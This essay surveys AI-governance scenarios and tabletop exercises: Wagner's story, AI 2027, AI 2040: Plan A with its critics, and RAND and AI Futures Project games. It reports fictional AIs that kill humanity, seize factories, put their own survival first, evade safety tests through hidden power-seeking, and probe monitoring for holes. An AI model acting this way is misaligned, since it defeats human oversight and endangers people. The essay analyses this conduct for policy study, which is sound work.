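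Charter cities get permission from a national government to write some of their own laws. Wagner's example is Próspera in Honduras, which set out to write its own business and land-use regulations while remaining under the national constitution. In the story, such cities spread across Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia and try out new legal systems much as China's provinces do. A bad idea harms only one city, and people can leave. But a method that works for residents who chose to move there may not work for a country whose citizens disagree about what they want.

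None of these three would do much about AI directly. They are in the story because Wagner thinks people who want better institutions focus too much on reforming prestigious ones from within, and should also run small, radical experiments outside them.

### Covid-19 and the problem of time

Wagner's main reason for wanting better government is the response to covid-19. Wagner quotes the writer Gwern, who describes the pandemic as an existential risk "on easy mode". Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, the threat was easy to understand, and the virus spread over months while everyone could watch the case numbers. Cheap measures such as travel bans and contact tracing worked in some places, but most of the world still did badly. An AI catastrophe could be harder in all these respects.

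The comparison suggests that the quality of decisions matters, since governments facing the same virus got very different results. It doesn't show that prediction markets would have helped the worst of them. It also raises a problem for the plan, because governments too badly run to handle a pandemic have to reform themselves before they can handle AI. The story avoids this problem by having the revolution in government start by a lucky accident.

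Others who worry about AI draw the opposite conclusion from bad government and try not to depend on government. In their plan, a developer builds an aligned superintelligence and uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Wagner considers this a decent "Plan A", but thinks it may fail if progress is gradual and many developers have similar systems. Better government is a Plan B that different people can work on at the same time, and it would mostly buy time for technical research.

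The most serious objection is that reform is too slow. Wagner raised it in 2022, writing that better governance might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030. The story's dates were not unusually late for their time. Later that year, the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20%. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that AI researchers' median forecasts moved from the 2040s in 2020 to around 2030 in 2025.

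In the story, sixteen years pass between the first local experiments and the Delhi Accords. A similar process starting in 2027 would produce a treaty in 2043, about thirteen years after those researchers expect AGI. As of December 2026, AI already writes most of the software at the leading developers, but no country chooses its laws by prediction market. The first agreements on AI safety, such as the White House accord of September 2026, came from existing institutions.

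The objection is weaker against reforms that work on their own. An agency can use better forecasts next year without waiting for futarchy, and AI may speed up the work of designing and testing reforms, as it does in the story. Slowing AI down would also leave more time, but existing governments would have to agree on the slowdown first, which reverses the order of events in Wagner's history.

### Opposite institutions with the same happy ending

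"Core Central", by seven academics, won the other second prize and reached the required ending with very different institutions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a single AGI system governs the whole world, which eventually moves beyond nation states. CSER, a Cambridge research centre where most of the team worked, says people deal with the system through humanoid "avatars", which serve as teachers, doctors and companions and constantly exchange information with the core. Almost everything in Core Central depends on one system, whereas Wagner's citizens keep choosing the goals and can compare rival systems of government. Such dependence is among Rost's main objections to giving a superintelligence authority.

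Mako Yass won first prize with "To Light", which relies on radical transparency. In *Imagine*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with Yass, the host describes tests that reveal an AI system's intentions and predictions before it is released. Researchers might report, for example, that a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Such a shocking finding leads to a global alliance, whose best thinkers work together in secure virtual spaces to build a safe AGI. This is an attractive alternative to Wagner's near-war because the warning comes from an inspection rather than an accident. But it requires a test that reveals a system's intentions even if the system detects that it is being tested.

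A third winning entry depicts a world with hardly any working institutions. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a world where today's power structures have eroded and people struggle to agree on what is real, yet life remains fairly calm.

The rules guaranteed a good 2045, so stories can reach it through strong institutions, a single ruling AI or institutional decay, and the ending is not evidence for any of them. Wagner describes the task as telling the most realistic story possible under unrealistic constraints, and warns readers not to take any of the entries as a sign that alignment will work itself out. Wagner also says of the lucky accident that starts the reforms, "in the real world, I don’t think we’ll be so lucky."

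The story can offer a path whose steps fit together, and some ideas worth trying separately. The organisers had reason to hope for this, since several of their policy projects began at an earlier worldbuilding event in 2019. The story's Flash Crash War, for instance, suggests a precaution that requires no new form of government. The United States and China could agree that officers must confirm an AI system's recommendation before forces move. Oatley had in mind the real case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who recognised a warning of a nuclear attack as an error.

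Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, proposed a useful way to judge such stories in a comment on the Future of Life Institute announcement. He advised starting from a realistic world and changing only what people do, even if doing it would be very hard. He feared that contestants would instead get their happy endings by changing facts that nobody controls, such as how hard alignment is or whether a clear warning comes in time. Optimistic stories written about covid-19 in January 2020, for example, would have made the virus less infectious and masks more effective, and a government that planned from them might have imposed lockdowns strict enough to do damage but too weak to stop the virus.

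Wagner later admitted that the story makes the new institutions seem effortless and inevitable, but hoped it would inspire people to put in the effort. That is a minor fault by Kokotajlo's standard, because people could choose to adopt futarchy, however unlikely that is. The Flash Crash War is harder to excuse, because nobody can arrange the kind of crisis the treaty depends on, one that frightens everyone, does little lasting harm and comes a few years before AI becomes truly superhuman.

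## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario written to test a policy

Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, advised the worldbuilders to start from a realistic world and change only what people do. Four years later his group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario that mostly follows that advice.

The group's first big scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), was a forecast. In it, an invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its research until a system named Agent-4 makes that research 50 times as fast. OpenBrain's staff can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, whose successors eventually kill everyone. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down and builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, which gives a handful of officials and executives unprecedented power. Millions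 of people read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The authors wanted neither ending. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is their account of what governments should do instead.

### Testing a policy by writing the story

The method comes from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project. The group argues that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which the policy makes the world better. It thinks many proposals about AGI fail this test.

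Some policy proposals turn out to have little content when their supporters have to write down what would happen. Supporters of a democratic, multinational project to build AGI, for example, may find that they had no particular project in mind. Proposals to retrain workers rely on a poor comparison with earlier waves of automation, when retraining helped because new jobs appeared, whereas AGI could do the new jobs too. Plans to beat China to AGI often end with the victory and leave out what the United States would do next. If it had a year's lead, it could sabotage China's projects, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

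A story can also show that a policy misses the main danger. If Congress had made AI developers strictly liable for harm before the events of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would still have had to choose between using an AI it couldn't trust and letting DeepCent take the lead, and no court could have ruled in time to matter. The group accepts that liability may prevent smaller harms, because courts would still exist afterward to make someone pay.

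Writers should also keep checking that everyone in the story is following their own incentives. This test is close to a Nash equilibrium in race models, and it helps writers spot treaties that are unrealistic because their members stop looking for ways out once they have signed. One reader replied that governments don't follow their incentives like this, and that a televised insult from Xi Jinping would change American AI policy more than any shift in the national interest. If so, a story in which every government acts sensibly may be less realistic than one in which some act on impulse.

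Writing the scenario changed the group's own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. While writing this part, they realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up covid-19 vaccines, and moved verification up their real list of priorities. An arms control expert might have pointed out the same problem without the exercise.

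Failing the test is much stronger evidence against a plan than passing it is in the plan's favor. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which the client should insist on but shouldn't treat as enough to award the contract. Scenario scrutiny also examines a single plan, whereas scenario planning explores many possible futures and prepares for each.

### Counting the chips and stopping training

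Thomas Larsen started the Plan A project and had the final say on its content, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are among the five other authors. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its one large liberty is to have the American government make only good choices, while everyone else behaves normally and cheats when cheating benefits them.

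For 2027, "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends fairly modest steps, such as paying for verification research, requiring more openness from developers and hiring officials who can evaluate models. In the scenario, a series of alarming incidents then convinces the US government that it can't control AI while racing China. Around 2029 the president proposes joint rules, and China accepts, largely because it is losing the race and would prefer a draw.

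Each country first declares where its AI chips are. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors at the factories can track every new one. Sales records help locate the old ones, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of existing chips. The two governments then move the chips into licensed data centres, where each can inspect the other's chips.

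Next, everyone stops training new models for about six months. People can still use existing models, so inspectors need a way to tell ordinary use from secret training. Under the proposed method, devices attached to a data centre's network cables record a fingerprint of the data passing through. Inspectors then repeat some of the work on other computers, using the model the owner declared. If the results don't match, the chips were doing something other than the declared work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

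### Publishing the research

In "AI 2040: Plan A", training resumes in 2030 under a rule called total research transparency. Developers must publish their algorithms, code and experiments, but not customers' conversations or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could copy and run the model, strip its safeguards and use it to design weapons. To prevent leaks, the research data centres can send out only about one megabyte per second, or some 30 terabytes a year, and a public database keeps a copy of everything they send. Anyone can pay to run experiments in these data centres.

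Publication is meant to solve several problems. Regulators would no longer depend on the companies' own experts, which would make regulatory capture harder. Outsiders could check whether a developer had trained a model to favour the company or a political party. Publication would also remove much of the reward for racing, as it does in Gan's model.

For example, today's models often reason in words that people can read, which helps developers catch misbehaviour. A company might switch to unreadable reasoning because it works better. If its rivals got the method immediately, the company would lose a safety check and gain no advantage over them.

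Secret projects would get the methods too. AI 2040's rough guess is that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak with full publication, compared with 47% if auditors saw everything but published only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. It still favors full publication because it considers bad regulation a bigger worry than secret projects. It also admits that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them.

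Séb Krier, who works for an AI developer, objects that forced publication would destroy the incentive to invent better algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that removing this incentive is the purpose, because new algorithms are hard to keep secret and nobody can take them back once they spread.

A reader of that exchange would rather inspect a model's weights than its code, since researchers have more tools for inspecting weights. One author then conceded that the response had been somewhat misleading, because most training data would stay in a closed database that only AI systems could search. Larsen also says that Plan A could work with less transparency. That makes the plan easier to adopt, but any reduction from full publication restores some of the reward for racing.

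### Slower growth, and a way to undo it

Governments in the scenario try to make most of their progress by adding chips, because they can destroy chips if something goes wrong. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then by 25% to 100% a year. Companies trade permits within the agreed limits. The governments also stop any economy from more than doubling in a year, and keep the most dangerous industries in special zones that all parties can monitor.

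Equal limits matter because small differences in growth compound. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would pull ahead ninefold in ten years and could crush China. Within each country, a "citizen's dividend" shares out the gains, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033. The dividend has to replace wages because only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

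The deal could still collapse, and countries would then race with far more chips than before. "AI 2040" addresses this risk with "mutually assured compute destruction", which lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the other country. In case someone defeats the codes, each country also builds its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal breaks down, each side moves to seize the other's sites, and the owners destroy their own chips to prevent their capture.

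Kokotajlo prefers this to missiles landing near Washington. He doesn't insist on Canada, and expects some country to volunteer in return for money or influence over AI.

### The pause from 2035 and the handover in 2040

In the mid-2030s the governments stop making AI more capable once systems are about as capable as the best human experts in every field. Developers set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment without assuming that they are trustworthy. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, human monitors investigate anything suspicious, and teams of testers keep trying to break the security.

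Kokotajlo thinks a decade might not be long enough for human researchers alone to solve alignment. A billion aligned AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might solve it in a few years. If they don't, the pause continues.

A reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the world could contain millions of expert AI systems for years without someone producing superintelligence. The scenario addresses this by making publicly available models bad at AI research and running the others only in monitored data centres, so it depends heavily on the monitoring.

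By 2040 the developers are confident that their AI systems are aligned, and governments give these systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, thinks this is much too quick. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and the handover comes a year later, before most citizens could understand or consent to it. Ngo advised removing every date after the deal. Alexander says the 2040 explosion is there to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long. The AI Futures Project concedes that it may be very hard to make AI systems wise enough about philosophical questions to take on such a role, and one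 of the authors wishes they had thought about this more carefully.

### A longer halt

The scenario also describes Plan S, a much longer worldwide pause in making AI more capable. Plan S needs simpler institutions because inspectors have to count chips and check that nobody is training a large model, but they don't need to see anyone's algorithms, and governments don't have to agree on which new models are safe.

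The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty of this kind, which would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The institute admits that the world would go without some useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose secrets. It also sees some risk of authoritarian abuse, though it thinks the risk is smaller than on the current course.

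Plan A is sympathetic to such a halt but doubts that it would last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. During a halt, chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a small hidden laboratory could train a dangerous AI. Plan A says that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and it would prefer to use that time to learn from more capable AI. It says that people who expect the halt to last, and who doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety, should prefer Plan S.

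The difference is smaller than it looks, because Plan A also includes a pause that may have to last indefinitely. That pause starts in 2035 under a deal from 2029, so if treaties tend to collapse within a decade or so, the deal would probably collapse within a few years of the pause starting.

One reader suggested making a halt more durable by dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. Kokotajlo replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had advanced AI.

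### "Dry tinder"

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. The deal holds back the algorithms that could set off an intelligence explosion, while the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, 100 times as much compute makes it 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and 10,000 times as much makes it 625 times as fast (5⁴). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

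A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take time however many chips there are. For example, more compute won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to give a result. The last column below shows what happens if such waiting takes up a tenth of the original year.

| Growth in compute | Speed-up | Length of a one-year explosion | Length if a tenth of the year is fixed |
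|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 times | 73 days | 102 days |
| 100-fold (2033) | 25 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 625 times | 14 hours | 37 days |

Governments would have some chance to react in five weeks but almost none in 14 hours, so the objection is much weaker if even a small part of the research has to wait for results. It still matters, because an explosion that takes five weeks is far more dangerous than one that takes a year.

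How much this matters also depends on the danger without the plan. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if the risk was only 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, building all those data centres could cause the disaster the plan is meant to prevent.

"AI 2040: Plan A" relies on mutual destruction to remove the extra chips in time. Davidson doubts this would work. If inspectors took several days to detect cheating, the intelligence explosion might already be over, and the cheater could have millions of expert AI systems searching for holes in the monitoring. The cheater might also copy its best models elsewhere before losing its data centres, or send troops to defend them.

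Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of both economies, because otherwise the United States could quickly rebuild. China's relative position would get worse too. Under the plan, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, a ratio of roughly one to two. With only the chips in storage left, the ratio would be roughly one to ten. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would discourage countries from punishing a cheater.

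Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also recreate the conditions of the Flash Crash War in Wagner's story, where automated systems nearly started a war over ambiguous signals.

A more cautious alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Algorithms leak more easily, and progress through them may produce AI that is harder to understand. But governments could add chips later, whereas reversing a chip build-up would mean destroying extremely valuable property. Davidson leans towards this option but is sympathetic to Plan A. Larsen accepts much of the argument, writing that building the data centres makes sense only if faster growth has large benefits and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable.

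The five-times rule also supports one of the scenario's claims. A secret project with 1.5% of the compute would be about 19 times slower, so an intelligence explosion that takes the main developers a year would take it 19 years. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should be even more afraid of today's developers, who could then do it in months. Leaked algorithms would shorten the 19 years, but the argument is still a good answer to the common worry that a slowdown would let whoever cheats win.

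### Who decides what is too dangerous

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn argues that Plan A explains how countries would watch and punish each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The US president phones Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and eventually Xi gives way. More generally, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

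International agreements usually exist to replace that kind of contest. The World Trade Organization has a procedure for disputes so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. Governments would be reluctant to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps come between a complaint and the destruction of the data centres.

1a3orn adds that radar can show whether someone has launched a missile, whereas experts would disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. A country might also start the destruction for unrelated reasons, such as depending less on AI than its rival.

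Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and still think they chose well. He would welcome a better procedure, and thinks even an unstructured deal would be better than the status quo. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce, he compares the arrangement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly even though their countries distrusted each other.

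The comparison only partly helps, because those allies could see their common enemy's armies, while the signatories of Plan A would be arguing about whether the enemy was there. Scenario scrutiny should also catch gaps like the missing procedure. Plan A includes the scene, but has the two presidents reach the right answer.

### Privacy and the power of the state

The devices that detect secret training could also let governments read what people ask AI systems. 1a3orn points out that almost every business, campaign and private decision in the scenario involves AI, so reading those conversations would give governments access to nearly everything. The plan allows some services to delete conversations immediately but limits their compute. Measured in H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, the limits are 100,000 with a full guarantee of deletion, 100 million with a partial one and 100 billion with none,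 which leaves one chip in a million with full privacy. The plan also bans the release of advanced models that people could run on their own computers.

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander stresses that data centres training AI would have to publish only basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to. This is reassuring about training, but 1a3orn worries mostly about the data centres that serve customers.

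Kokotajlo conceded more, saying the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. He also asked which rival plan would protect privacy better, and thought only Plan S had a serious claim to do so.

Krier objects more broadly to Plan A as central planning, in which an elite decides what research to allow, limits the world's compute and hands out valuable permits. He thinks that people underestimate how much worse states have been than companies, and that Plan A would give states the tools for repression. He would rather let societies learn by trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as engineered pandemics.

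The authors answer that private companies would still build the AI, each country would regulate its own, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous research, based on evidence anyone could examine. A ten-year delay would also leave far more room for trial and error than a race lasting months. These are good replies to the charge that one body would run everything, but limiting the world's compute is a central decision even if companies can trade the permits.

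The authors argue that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block its sales with export controls. One reader noted that a president who tries this today suffers politically and may lose in court. One of the authors then acknowledged that Plan A involves governments more than the status quo does, and called this a real downside for anyone who expects them to use the power badly. The authors also admit that they don't much like their proposal for a heavy tax on AI that persuades people.

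### Whether either country would sign

Ngo thinks "AI 2040: Plan A" exaggerates the race between the United States and China, because AI will disrupt politics inside both countries long before superintelligence arrives. American parties already fear that their opponents will use AI against them, and Chinese leaders care most about stability, so both governments may become cautious for their own reasons. But if experts keep telling them that racing is natural, they may race because of that advice. A treaty would also last longer if it built on domestic laws that people already supported, and leaders would find it harder to use as an excuse for gathering power.

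Kokotajlo mostly agrees, which is the authors' largest concession. He told 80,000 Hours that the scenario should perhaps have had the United States regulate its own developers first and approach China only if China raced ahead. One rule he suggests would require developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from copying American work.

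An agreement also has to offer each side something. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, both of which Washington would refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China down. Better inspections can't resolve this dispute because it is about who gains.

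China may not think it needs a deal either. 1a3orn estimates the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. Kokotajlo accepted that the case for Chinese agreement would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger in being a few months behind, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That makes some agreement more likely in general, but whichever country is ahead at the time has less reason to sign.

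Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, and the authors expect leading AI companies to oppose one strongly. Yet the scenario assumes good behaviour only from the American government. The authors examine China's incentives in detail, down to a secret project under a hydroelectric dam, but don't examine Washington's. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement offered a more natural story, in which politicians compete to sound tough on unpopular AI companies until the government takes them over.

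The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Alexander defends publishing it despite these odds, for much the same reason that Watney wants AI laws drafted before a shock.

Whether this one could be ready is partly an engineering question. Harack (2025) concludes in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could verify some kinds of AI agreement and that research now would make this cheaper, though detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles. Alexander thinks the equipment for Plan A would take a year or two to develop. But progress so far is poor. The makers of *Fides*, an open-source test version of the network device, report that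 the hardware firm Amodo Design divided the work into 17 parts and found four under way, six not started and seven not on track. One part is wiping a rack of computers so that nobody can hide a model in its memory. In an early test, this took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. If this work is unfinished when a president wants a deal in 2028 or 2029, China will have no good way to check an American promise.

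## Role-played AI crises and races

"AI 2040: Plan A" sets out what every government in its scenario does. In a tabletop exercise, those decisions are split among participants with their own aims. Each plays an official, a company or a country, hears what has happened so far and decides what to do next. A facilitator then works out the consequences and moves the story on. In scenario scrutiny, a writer imagines how each side would try to get out of a deal, while in an exercise real people try to do it.

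### The race in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about an AI race. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, they choose which research to fund and which policies to adopt, and they can bargain between turns. AI keeps getting more capable as the game goes on. Facilitators decide whether an action works, sometimes by rolling dice.

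In 2024 the researchers behind the game analysed 43 sessions held over four years. They relied on the facilitators' observations because they had no full record of every move. Races made the simulated world less stable, and good endings nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because a team that can steal a rival's AI doesn't need to beat that rival at research.

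The racing is the least surprising of these results, because the game puts companies and governments in competition from the start. The players' difficulty with agreements is more informative, because they were free to keep their promises. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden racing undermines restraint.

Facilitators' memories are weak evidence for more exact claims. People remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and someone who has run a game many times has probably formed a view of what it teaches. Even perfect records would not give real-world odds. If treaties had collapsed in 30 of the 43 games, that would not mean a real treaty had a 70% chance of collapsing, because the designers chose how tempting it was to cheat.

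### Committees facing an AI crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, has adapted one of its older role-playing formats to AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier exercise in this format, in which security officials and telecommunications executives dealt with an imaginary attack on information systems. Before that, RAND had used the format to study nuclear proliferation.

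In the new series, "Day After AGI", ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Over two hours, the committee gets two briefings on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and, after each, debates what to recommend. The second briefing usually brings worse news. Nobody plays China or the AI system, so opposition comes only from within the committee. Researchers can therefore learn little from these exercises about how a rival would respond to a policy, and more about how ready officials are.

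According to RAND's Girven, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 people per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a role-played race to AGI. The players, sitting as a committee, first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already built AGI and asks the government for help. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

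People in the same room, with the same briefing, split over whether to race, mostly because they held different beliefs about AGI. They disagreed about the payoffs, which are fixed and known to everyone in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage. That seems sensible, but it could make a race worse, because the players who favoured racing would win the argument if the assessors concluded that the advantage was lasting.

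*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players form a committee that doesn't know who is responsible. They wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected, and these were hard to combine because some were directed against China and others needed its help. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

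A week later in the story, the committee learns that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are. Players considered options ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively by this point.

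In the third scenario, Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or just added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or target the people likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also be useful against a natural virus.

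### What the players lacked

Players kept having to act on facts they couldn't check. In Two Moonshots, their only evidence that the company had built AGI was the company's own claim. The Robot Insurgency players wanted some way to capture and study the AI agents quickly, but many noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran RAND's format once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. These ministers, too, could not test the model independently, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risks.

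The ministers also had a conflict of interest, because their own government had publicly backed and funded the developer. Acting against it would have meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company they considered a national asset. Regulatory capture can happen this way without any lobbying, and many governments now want AI champions of their own. In the second turn, another developer released a similar model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. Any leverage the ministers had over the first developer was then of little use.

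In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players questioned whether the United States could shut down large numbers of robots and vehicles even if the president ordered it. Private companies, some of them foreign, make and run these machines, and the government would need to know where the machines are. Some players suggested building in physical off switches. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. These concerns are reasonable because whoever controls the switches could use them for other purposes.

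Many of the missing plans were more ordinary. The European officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. The Robot Insurgency players had no detailed list of infrastructure to disconnect, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. In all four runs, they thought it would help to have a back channel to China, set up in advance, for talking about rogue AI. Players in two runs wanted a plan for talking to the public but couldn't agree on what to ask people to do. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

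Players found some precautions that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. These are probably the report's most useful suggestions, because they can be carried out before anyone identifies the attacker.

Much of what the players asked for has little to do with AI. Secure communications, backups for the power and food supply, and early warning of disease would help in many emergencies. That lends some support to Watney's view that a government that works well in general will also handle AI better. But evaluating a model independently, which the Europeans could not do, takes specialist skills that a government could lack even if it were excellent at disaster relief.

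Governments may not be able to fill all these gaps in time. In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to suggest what others could do. For example, developers could set up formal routes for staff to report a danger, and insurers and large customers could make safety a condition of doing business. These steps need no new law, but they depend on market pressure, which Askell and colleagues consider weak for AI.

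### When someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise, which its staff also offer to other groups. Unlike in RAND's, one person plays the AI. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, with AI improving as fast as in *AI 2027*.

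Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI and rolled dice to decide what it valued. The resulting AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Rolling dice is a neat way to deal with the uncertainty about alignment, because the other players can't assume that the AI is either friendly or hostile. Adler points out that a human can't come up with the plans of a superintelligence, so the game may make the AI too easy to beat.

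The game may also make some things too easy for the AI. One participant, who has played two versions, found the AI players extremely persuasive and wasn't sure real systems would be. In the first version, based on Plan A, an unusually capable and worried American government led the world into a pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the capable and worried government while everyone else behaved more or less as expected, and the AI won easily. China couldn't get a pause because it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't believe in the danger. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained harder, though it had little time because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

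The comparison suggests that Plan A depends heavily on the American government behaving well. But there was only one game of each kind, and the AI's values and the players' skill can differ between games, so either could account for part of the result.

The second game also revealed two problems that an author working alone might have missed. The American developers' safety tests failed to detect the AI's power-seeking because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided anyway. And when missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, Taiwan's chip factories became more important, since each month's output was now a larger share of the remaining chips. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction might therefore end in a struggle over the factories.

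### How much the games can prove

One exercise is enough to reveal a gap. If experienced officials can't say who would call Beijing or which systems to shut down first, somebody should find out whether a plan exists. There may be one that the players hadn't heard of. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One run had a single official among its 12 players, while another had only officials. The gaps are therefore leads to follow up, and someone with access to the real plans could check many of them in an afternoon.

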